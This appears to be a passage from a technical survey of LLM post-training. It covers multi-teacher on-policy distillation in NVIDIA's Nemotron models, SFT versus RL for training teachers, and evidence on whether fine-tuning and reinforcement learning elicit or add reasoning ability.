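*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a much fuller account of such a pipeline. NVIDIA released the model in June 2026, with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Its supervised stage used up to about 70 billion tokens, compared with about 4.3 billion in R1's large supervised set. Other companies' models wrote most of the main reasoning, chat and tool-use examples:

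| Part of the SFT data | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|
| Maths with tools (1.8 million examples) | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Maths without tools (1.9 million), and proofs | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale |
| Competitive programming (3.5 million) | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chat | GLM-5 |
| Web search | MiniMax 2.1, MiniMax 2.5, GLM 5.1, GPT-OSS-120B |
| Fixing faults in software | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B |
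| Command-line tasks (370,000 conversations) | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Reasoning at medium length | GPT-OSS-120B |

GLM and MiniMax are Chinese model families. NVIDIA chose GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher for programming because its reasoning is good and of a suitable length. Yang and colleagues compared eleven teachers and found it among the weaker ones, but they tested only mathematics and used much smaller student models.

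This mixture mostly uses different teachers for different domains, although Falcon-H1R's developers had done better with a single teacher when their questions covered several subjects. In software and search, NVIDIA combined several teachers within each domain. For software, it deliberately paired a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't, so that the student would learn different ways of solving a problem. It also removed software examples that showed bad habits, such as endless cycles of editing and testing, or changing the code without running any tests.

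### From mixed RL to two rounds of distillation

Unlike DeepSeek, NVIDIA kept the mixed RL stage. It applied GRPO to the fine-tuned model on all task types together, with 16 rollouts per problem, and used the resulting model as the student for distillation.

Meanwhile, NVIDIA trained more than ten expert teachers, which did not all start from the same place:

- The software teacher started from the base model and had its own SFT before RL.
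- The office-work teacher started from the model that had finished the general SFT stage.
- The reasoning teacher started from the student. NVIDIA gave it another 40 billion tokens of SFT, mostly solutions by DeepSeek-V4 models, and then more RL.
- The teacher for instructions and factual accuracy also started from the model after mixed RL. It had further RL that rewarded it for declining to answer when unsure.

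NVIDIA first distilled the general and agentic teachers into the student. It then trained more teachers, starting from the improved student, and used them alongside the earlier ones in a second round of distillation. For subjects without an expert, a copy of the student from before distillation served as the teacher.

### The multi-teacher objective

In both rounds, NVIDIA trains the student to maximize

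J = Σᵢ λᵢ × E[ Σₜ ( log pᵢ(yₜ | sₜ) − log p(yₜ | sₜ) ) ]

The outer sum runs over the domains, and λᵢ is the weight of domain i. E is the average over problems from that domain and over the answers y that the student writes to them. The inner sum runs over the tokens of an answer. At position t, sₜ is the problem and everything the student has written so far, pᵢ is the probability that domain i's teacher gives to the student's next token, and p is the student's probability for it. The difference is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Only one teacher scores each answer, so teachers in different domains can't give the same token conflicting scores.

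To save time, NVIDIA writes answers, scores them and updates the student in parallel. By the time an answer reaches the update, an older copy of the student has written it. The working version of the objective corrects for this:

average of Σₜ mₜ × cₜ × min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ )

- Aₜ is the token's advantage, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the probability under a recent copy of the student.
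- cₜ is the probability under that recent copy divided by the probability under the older copy that wrote the answer.
- rₜ is the probability under the student now being updated divided by the probability under the recent copy. The clip function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.
- mₜ is 0 for tokens that NVIDIA leaves out because the copies disagree too much about them, and 1 for the rest.

Suppose the recent copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The advantage is then log 3, or about 1.10. If the older copy gave the token 0.25, cₜ is 0.8 and the token counts for slightly less. With ε at 0.2, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.24.

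NVIDIA doesn't need GRPO's group of rollouts because the advantages come directly from the teacher. It uses one rollout per problem and found no benefit from using more.

### One token or the whole vocabulary?

DeepSeek and NVIDIA use different amounts of the teacher's prediction. NVIDIA compares probabilities only for the token the student wrote, while DeepSeek compares them for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries.

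Suppose the student can continue with "so" or "but". It gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The full comparison gives a penalty of

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

every time. Using only the sampled token gives a penalty of about 0.41 when the student writes "so" and −1.39 when it writes "but". These also average 0.23, but any single value can be far off. DeepSeek argues that this noise often makes training unstable. Because storing full predictions from all the teachers would take too much memory, it stores each teacher's final internal state instead and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

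NVIDIA tried matching the teacher's whole distribution, or just its most likely tokens, but saw no improvement, and results on some agentic tests, such as Terminal Bench, were consistently worse. It suspects that a teacher's full predictions become unreliable after text the teacher would almost never write, so copying all of them adds errors. NVIDIA calls these experiments preliminary, and DeepSeek gives no scores for the two methods, so the question remains open. NVIDIA's teachers may also have been less familiar with the student's writing, which could explain the disagreement.

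### Teachers that could not simply be merged

NVIDIA got poor results when it distilled directly from teachers whose training had differed substantially from the student's. Many of the teachers had gone through their own SFT on different data. NVIDIA's explanation is that they had learned to reason differently from the student, so its answers were unfamiliar to them and their scores became less reliable.

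NVIDIA therefore added a brief warm-up before distillation, giving the student a very small amount of SFT on data like the teacher's. Like a cold start, the warm-up prepares a model to learn from text it writes itself. NVIDIA compared distillation with and without the warm-up on three tests: GDPVal (professional office tasks), BrowseComp (web research), and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level questions in many subjects).

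| Test | Student before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE, without tools | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

With the warm-up, the student closed 86% of its gap to the teacher on GDPVal, compared with 31% without it. On BrowseComp, it closed 67% with the warm-up and 10% without.

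The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from better distillation, because NVIDIA gives no scores for the student after the warm-up but before distillation. For office work, the warm-up used complete solutions by a stronger model, and imitating those could have raised the GDPVal score by itself.

On HLE, the warm-up added only 0.4 points. NVIDIA's explanation is that the reasoning teacher had improved partly by training on 40 billion tokens that the student had never seen, so the teacher could follow lines of reasoning that the student almost never wrote. On-policy distillation gives little direct help with such reasoning, and a very small warm-up can't replace that much training.

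This explanation is plausible but incomplete. With the same teacher, the student closed 51% of the gap on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, but only 17% on HLE. HLE may depend more on facts the student hasn't learned, which a teacher can't easily supply by scoring the student's outputs.

### What each stage added

NVIDIA also reports scores after every stage, and a selection appears below. A model scores higher on the hallucination test when it invents fewer answers to factual questions.

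| Test | After SFT | After mixed RL | After round 1 | After round 2 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 34.5 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp | 14.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 85.1 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 4.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

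Mixed RL improved olympiad maths and competitive programming only slightly, where the model already scored about 85 after SFT on millions of examples. It helped far more with web research and with avoiding invented answers. Most of the gain from distillation came in the first round, and the LiveCodeBench score fell by a point in the second.

On Terminal Bench, the student scored 4 points higher than its teacher. The improvement was largest on data-science tasks, and NVIDIA suggests that the student applied skills from the office-work teacher to them.

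### Nemotron 3.5 Super

Four months later, NVIDIA changed how it prepared the teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two smaller models, Super with 120 billion parameters and Lightning with 30 billion. For Super, NVIDIA used newer models to write the reasoning examples: Kimi K3 for maths and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. It removed reasoning answers shorter than 5,000 tokens.

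NVIDIA noticed that the best number of passes through the examples depended on which model had written them. Reasoning scores largely levelled off after one pass through V4 Pro's examples but kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's, perhaps because K3 puts more information into each sentence. The student models also differed, since the V4 Pro result comes from Ultra. The newer report calls V4 Pro the main reasoning teacher for Ultra, but Ultra's report mentions V4 Pro only in connection with the separate reasoning expert, so the V4 Pro result may concern that expert.

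NVIDIA then applied 120 steps of mixed RL and used the resulting model as both the student and the starting point for its teachers. It trained the agentic and reasoning teachers further with RL alone. This removes the main cause NVIDIA had proposed for Ultra's failed merges. NVIDIA's description of Super's distillation includes no SFT warm-up.

Some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then fell, so NVIDIA divided the work into two stages. The table gives each teacher's share of the problems.

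| Teacher | Stage 1 (30 steps) | Stage 2 (40 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Chat and human preferences | 20% | 30% |
| Using tools on images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | – | 20% |
| Video | – | 20% |
| Copy of the student at the start of the stage | 5% | 10% |

The copy of the student gives no training signal while the two models' predictions match, and pulls the student back when they diverge. In stage 2, NVIDIA used this copy as the teacher for the agentic and reasoning problems so that the student would keep what it had learned in stage 1.

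NVIDIA also softened the teachers' scores in stage 2 by replacing the teacher's probability with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. If the student writes "1 is prime" with a probability of 0.5 for "prime" and the teacher's probability is 0.01, the mixed probability is 0.402, and the advantage is about −0.22 instead of −3.9. No token's advantage can fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22, so a single odd word can't dominate an update.

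The finished Super model scored 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, beating Ultra with about a fifth as many active parameters. But NVIDIA had also given Super's base model another trillion tokens of distillation from Ultra's base model, and extra training on software data, so we can't tell from the score how much the new way of preparing teachers helped. Lightning, the smaller model, had SFT and RL but no multi-teacher stage.

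### Should SFT or RL produce the teachers?

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice more directly in *TRAIN4MERGE*. They also surveyed earlier work and found that practice varies widely. In one project, Xiaomi trained its experts by RL from a general SFT model and started the student from the same model. For MiMo-V2-Flash, it used some teachers trained by SFT and others trained by RL.

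| Pipeline | Where the teachers start | How they train | Mixed RL for the student first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Base model | SFT, then RL | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Several different stages | SFT, RL or both | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Mostly the student itself | Mostly RL | Yes |
| Xiaomi's RL experts | General SFT model | RL | No |

Huang and colleagues trained pairs of teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, one by SFT and one by RL, on three tasks: operating phone apps, solving geometry problems and finding items in screenshots. They chose versions of the teachers with similar scores, then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-9B.

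| Task | Original model | SFT teacher | Its student | RL teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 17.66 | 22.79 | 19.94 | 23.36 | 24.22 |
| Geometry | 79.70 | 88.52 | 90.68 | 84.19 | 91.51 |
| Screenshots | 65.19 | 68.24 | 70.36 | 67.71 | 71.22 |

The RL teacher produced the better student every time, even in geometry, where the teacher itself scored 4 points lower than the SFT teacher. When all three teachers were distilled into one student, the RL group's student averaged 60.04 and the SFT group's 58.97, but the SFT group's student was 3 points better at geometry.

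Huang and colleagues think the reason is that RL changes a model's parameters less than SFT does. For phone apps, they also trained a third teacher with SFT followed by RL. The total change in the parameters was 2.27 for SFT, 1.77 for SFT followed by RL, and 0.53 for RL alone, and the teachers' students scored 19.94, 21.37 and 24.22 respectively. The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely next tokens also grew faster with the RL teacher.

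The evidence is limited. The 4.27-point lead on phone apps is 15 more successes in 351 attempts, which could plausibly be due to chance, and the other two gaps are under a point. Huang and colleagues also picked each student's best version by its test score.

Still, the result fits NVIDIA's experience with Ultra, where teachers that had gone through different SFT were hard to learn from. It is not a reason to skip SFT, because all these teachers and students started from a model that could already do the tasks to some extent. A developer can give all the models the same SFT first and then use only RL to create the experts, as Xiaomi did in its RL-expert project and NVIDIA largely did for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

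### Tasks outside the distillation data

A student can match its teachers on the tasks it was trained on and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026). They used RL to train separate copies of the model on three sets of maths problems, then distilled each into a fresh copy.

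On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On the harder AMC and AIME competitions, they averaged 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B. The teachers had fallen by 11.4 points, so part of the students' loss came from them. But when Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which was generally better than the student on the hard problems, the students still ended 3 points below where they had started.

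Students also had difficulty combining skills learned from different teachers. One student improved at programming with one teacher and at working with long documents with another. On questions about long programs, which require both skills, it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such combinations, students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher in relative terms.

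Broader data helped. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with problems from a more varied collection, the student taught by Qwen3-32B beat the original model on all five maths tests. However, this comparison uses pass@8 for AIME, while the earlier ones use average accuracy, so the AIME results are not directly comparable.

Another remedy was to mix in problems from other subjects, with the original model as the teacher. Mixing in programming problems raised one student's score on AIME 2025 from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered its GSM8K score by only 0.2 points. NVIDIA's anchor works on the same principle.

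These results reflect the narrow training data more than on-policy distillation itself. Mixed RL on the same maths problems lost 15.7 points on the harder competitions, compared with 11.2 for multi-teacher distillation. Large developers also use far more varied data than Wang and colleagues did. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B as the student, but a smaller test with a 235-billion-parameter model gave no sign that the problem becomes minor in larger models.

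Mixed RL sometimes beats distillation. Wang and colleagues trained a tiny model on two arithmetic operations and tested it on combinations of them. Distilled students levelled off at 80 to 90% accuracy, and models trained with mixed RL after a short supervised stage eventually overtook them. In RL, a checker can keep rewarding correct answers after a student has caught up with its teachers, whereas distillation only trains the student to write what the teachers would.

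## How much of the ability was present before the examples?

NVIDIA's supervised stages use billions of tokens, but in early 2025 several groups fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples and raised the models' scores in competition maths by tens of points. They argued that the models had acquired most of the ability in pre-training and that the examples only brought it out, which researchers call elicitation. If they are right, a model that learned little mathematics in pre-training should gain little from the same examples.

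### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded most of the questions that two Qwen models could already answer, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Another model graded the traces and marked only 53.6% correct.

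Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one more of AIME's 30 problems than training on the selected set. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave 36.7%, four problems fewer than the selected set.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same student on 817 examples, and it reached 57.1%. They measured its score before fine-tuning at 16.5%, ten points lower than Muennighoff and colleagues did, so the gains in the two papers are not directly comparable. When Ye and colleagues instead fine-tuned the student on 100,000 short worked solutions, its score fell to 6.5%, although that set must have contained far more mathematics.

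AIME covers algebra, counting, geometry and number theory, and 817 examples seem too few to teach all of that. Ye and colleagues limited each example to 16,384 tokens, so the whole set had at most 13.4 million tokens. Alibaba had pre-trained Qwen2.5 on more than a million times as many.

An experiment in *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how much text a model needs to learn new facts. Yang trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total, then asked it questions about them without showing it the texts. The model did worse than before training. Training on 455 million tokens of varied discussion that GPT-4 generated from the same texts raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Facts from stories and articles are not the same as mathematical methods, but the comparison makes it unlikely that a few million tokens of reasoning traces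 taught the student models much new mathematics.

Yang draws the strongest conclusion from s1, that post-training can't elicit a capability the model never acquired in pre-training. As worded, this is nearly true by definition, since an ability must exist before it can be elicited. The disagreement is about whether post-training can also add abilities. The s1 and main LIMO results can't settle this, because both experiments used a student model that had already learned a lot of mathematics.

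Larger sets of examples also kept helping. Muennighoff and colleagues list a model of the same size that scored 63.3% after training on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. DeepSeek's own distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, had scored 72.6%. R1's traces may simply have been better training data than Gemini's, but Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model trained on 1,000 examples could ever reach 72.6%.

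### Correct steps or coherent steps?

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a student model learns from reasoning traces by damaging them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. In some versions they corrupted the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits with random ones. In others they left the content unchanged but shuffled steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. The averages in the table cover four maths tests.

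| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed, with their sentences | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 13.3 | 49.5 |
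| All steps taken from other problems | 10.0 | 44.5 |

With 70% of the digits random, hardly any calculation in the examples can have been right, so the examples could hardly have taught the student correct arithmetic. Since the student still calculated well enough to beat the original model, it must have learned arithmetic earlier. This is better evidence for elicitation than the small size of the datasets. *Style over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that students did comparably well even when some of the patterns they copied led to wrong answers.

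Li, Cao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Training on correct traces raised the average score by 9.6 points, compared with 6.4 for traces with wrong answers and 5.3 for traces with 70% random digits. Using flawed traces therefore removed between a third and nearly half of the benefit. The losses look small only when compared with the original model's score of 56.7. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many sound steps.

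The results for shuffled steps suggest that the student learned something from the examples. After training on the shuffled traces, it began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It had copied the order of the steps as well as their style. The case for elicitation is therefore stronger for mathematical knowledge than for the habit of developing a long, connected line of reasoning, which the student seems to have learned at least partly from the traces.

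Li, Cao and colleagues also measured their students' pass@k before fine-tuning. On OlympiadBench, a fine-tuned student was about as likely to solve a problem in one attempt as it had been in 2 to 16 attempts before fine-tuning. The students gained most where they could already reach correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved less than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, improved only marginally with fine-tuning.

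A long trace is somewhat like several attempts, because the model can try an approach, check it and try another. In a related run, the average answer on OlympiadBench grew from 1,275 to 8,616 tokens after fine-tuning, enough room for almost seven of the original answers. But the fine-tuned model must recognize the right result by itself. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model and took the most common one, it still did worse than the model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. The examples had evidently improved the model's ability to choose among approaches or correct them.

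### What base models have already read

If pre-training supplies the ability, the same examples should help a model with weaker pre-training less. Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5.

The two models have the same number of parameters, and Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to the better mathematical and programming text in Qwen2.5's pre-training. This comparison is the most direct test of elicitation in the small-data papers, but it has two weaknesses. The older model started out worse at maths, so its lower final scores don't show that it gained less. Alibaba had also trained both models further after pre-training, which could account for part of the difference.

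"Better pre-training" may itself include examples of reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models did about 60% better on maths questions when given the question without the template that usually tells a model to answer. The paper's explanation is that Alibaba may have pre-trained them on questions joined to their answers. If so, these models had already imitated many worked solutions before anyone fine-tuned them.

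Developers often add such text in mid-training, a late part of pre-training that uses a smaller, more selective mix of data. NVIDIA also partly distilled the base model of Nemotron 3.5 Super from a larger model, well before the supervised stage.

Model-written text can also enter pre-training data by accident. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that it did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI's models during the last phase of pre-training DeepSeek-V3-Base, when all the data came from the web. But it had noticed that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it says the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

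DeepSeek also writes that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and that this let it produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. DeepSeek infers the presence of these traces from the large amount of maths and code in the dataset and gives no count of them. Much of that text was presumably ordinary worked solutions, without the long passages of checking and backtracking that reasoning models write.

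Still, R1-Zero's base model had been trained on a great many solutions, so R1-Zero did not learn to reason without examples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found "aha moments" like R1-Zero's in nearly all the base models it examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base. This is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that R1-Zero hardly ever wrote "wait" early in training, since the base model could already have had the habit but shown it only rarely.

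DeepSeek's RL run with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model older than o1, rules out copying from o1 but not from worked answers by earlier chatbots.

Pre-training and imitation have probably become harder to tell apart since then. Anyone can download R1's traces, and more recent web text used for pre-training probably includes some of them. If a model trained on that text needs only a few examples to start reasoning at length, the examples may be eliciting a style it already learned from thousands of traces during pre-training.

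### Chess models with a known history

A researcher who controls everything a model reads can avoid this uncertainty. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess, which is simple enough for small models to learn and lets a program check every move. Their training followed the usual order:

1. **Pre-training.** Models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in games between people on the website Lichess. They saw only moves, with no commentary or reasoning.
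2. **SFT.** The models learned from synthetic traces for chess puzzles. To make a trace, Shen and colleagues sampled several possible continuations from a pre-trained chess model and arranged them as a tree, so that the trace explored one line and then went back to try another. The correct solution followed.
3. **RL.** The models practised on puzzles with GRPO and earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

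These traces contain no ordinary language, and the candidate moves come from a model trained only on human games. So a stronger teacher could not pass on its knowledge through the exploratory part, though the correct solution at the end did add information.

Shen and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from many different points in pre-training. The loss on unseen games at the end of pre-training strongly predicted puzzle accuracy after RL. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after a large amount. It was weaker for accuracy after SFT but before RL, which fits the earlier finding that scores at that point can be misleading.

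Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combine both effects in one formula:

accuracy after RL = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens and C the number of arithmetic operations used for RL. The function f gives the expected accuracy when C is 10²⁰, and g gives the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in C. For example, if g were 0.04, a tenfold increase would add four percentage points. In the fitted formula, g depends more on the amount of pre-training text than on the size of the model.

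The formula applies to puzzles of medium difficulty and only while accuracy is still rising, so it can't predict the accuracy at which RL would level off. Shen and colleagues had long enough runs with the 20-million-parameter model to estimate that level, and pre-training loss predicted it too.

This is much better evidence for the importance of pre-training than the comparison of two Qwen models, because Shen and colleagues chose the pre-training data themselves and used the same later stages throughout. The later stages still mattered, and RL improved pass@1 substantially in every run. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation to use for RL rose from 5% when the total was small to 32% when it was large. Extra pre-training helped a weak model more than RL did, but this reversed once the model played reasonably well.

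The benefit of the traces also depended on pre-training. SFT on the correct moves alone improved pass@1 at every model size. Adding the exploratory traces raised the larger models' pass@16, especially on hard puzzles, presumably because these models had learned enough good moves for a wider search to be worthwhile.

Shen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in mathematics. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens and saved 14 versions during training. They then trained each version with SFT on worked solutions, followed by RL on about 25,000 problems. Again, versions with lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, and versions pre-trained on more text improved faster. This agrees with the weak-supervision study, in which extra mathematical pre-training made Llama much more responsive to RL, and with a similar result for Llama-3.2-3B in *Understanding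 R1-Zero-Like Training*.

The maths experiment is harder to interpret than the chess one because about 30% of its text came from the mid-training corpus of OLMo 3, an open model. Such corpora commonly include questions with worked answers, so the versions with more pre-training had probably also been trained to imitate more worked answers. The experiment supports the claim that more mathematical text helps later RL, but it can't show which part of the text was responsible.

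### Which wrong answers could the examples correct?

Average scores don't show whether examples help with questions the student could almost answer or with questions that were beyond it. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases on medical questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Before and after training, they sampled 64 answers to each of 1,273 test questions and took the most common option as the model's choice. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%.

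Jiang and colleagues then sorted the questions by how often the original model had chosen the correct option:

| Rank of the correct option before training | Questions | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| First (already right) | 951 | 911 |
| Second | 196 | 123 (63%) |
| Third | 56 | 21 (38%) |
| Fourth | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| Never chosen in 64 samples | 48 | 7 (15%) |

Of the 159 questions that the model newly got right, it had already chosen the correct option at least once on 152. Most of the improvement came from the model's second most frequent answer becoming its most frequent. We would expect this if the examples elicited an ability the model already had. Llama's results also fit this explanation, since its small gains on OlympiadBench matched its low success rate over several attempts.

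The seven other questions are weak evidence that the examples taught new medicine. Where the original model had never chosen the correct option, the fine-tuned model chose it in 18.5% of samples on average, which is less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Guessing also weakens the case for elicitation a little, because a model that picks the correct option twice in 64 samples may have done so by chance, without any medical reason.

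The traces suggest that the student did not absorb its teacher's knowledge. Jiang and colleagues had another model judge each reasoning step separately for factual errors. Excluding steps the judge was unsure about, 30.6% of the student's steps contained errors before training and 50.3% after it, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. The student's share also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on questions it answered correctly both before and after training. The exact rates depend on the judge, but a clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them ranked the teacher and the two versions of the student in the same order. The student had become better at choosing an option and had learned to write like an expert, but it had not learned enough medicine to get the details right.

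The errors also increased in larger Qwen3 models and in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Mistral-7B, which started out much weaker, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6% and the share of steps with errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues believe that the examples gave this model competence it had lacked. If so, the same kind of examples can mostly bring out existing ability in one model and add new ability to another.

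## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning the model did not have?

The medical examples mostly helped a student choose answers it could already produce. RL seems even less likely to add anything new, because it can only reward what the model itself writes. Yet several experiments suggest that RL can teach models to solve problems they had practically never solved before. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which can mean three things:

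- The model becomes more likely to write a solution it could already write.
- It combines steps it knows into a solution it practically never wrote before.
- It uses a step it could not produce before.

In the primes problem, RL might make a model that reached 77 once in twenty attempts reach it every time. It might lead a model that could list primes and add numbers, but never did both in one answer, to combine them. Or it might teach a model to recognize primes when it had no way of doing so before. There is strong evidence that RL makes solutions the model can already produce more likely, and good evidence from controlled tasks that it can produce new combinations of existing skills. The evidence that it can teach entirely new steps is weak.

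### Better on one attempt, worse on hundreds

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RL, giving both many attempts at each problem. In mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but on every benchmark the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. One trained model led its base model by almost 30 points on a single attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

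Yue and colleagues found that the RL-trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. They reasoned that it should have solved more if RL had added abilities. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. They concluded that RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the upper limit on what the trained model can solve.

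By that standard, RL was far from the limit. In the Qwen2.5-7B run described earlier, the trained model's pass@1 was about 41 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues tried six RL methods, including PPO and GRPO, and all left a similarly large gap.

They found that distilled models, by contrast, often solved a wider range of problems than their base models, because a stronger teacher can supply patterns of reasoning the student lacks.

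### What pass@k leaves open

The conclusion depends on how many attempts we allow. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with enough attempts it would produce a correct solution, as would random typing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

But any such number imposes a sharp cutoff on a gradual difference. Suppose a base model solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000. In 1,024 attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving the first and a 1% chance of solving the second, so we would probably say it could already solve the first but not the second. If RL then raised both success rates to 30%, only the second increase would count as a new ability, even though both are the same kind of change.

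Lucky guesses are another difficulty. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model that varies its answers more could therefore score higher at large k without reasoning any better.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base models' success on these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny. They also found that base models overtook trained ones in programming, where guessing rarely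 works.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. According to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, RL did extend the base model's ability by that measure. Both results can be right if RL makes sound reasoning more common among correct answers without increasing the number of problems the model can answer at all.

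### Longer training and a few teacher traces

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, describe *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

More training can't help directly with a problem the model never solves, since GRPO learns nothing from it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a small number of examples. They repeated the following steps three times:

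1. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and noted how many attempts the model needed for its first success.
2. They chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems.
3. They applied GRPO to a range of problems that was hard for the model but still produced some successes.

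The tests of the method covered five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that RL doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve. With the teacher's solutions and selected problems, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, and pass@1 also rose.

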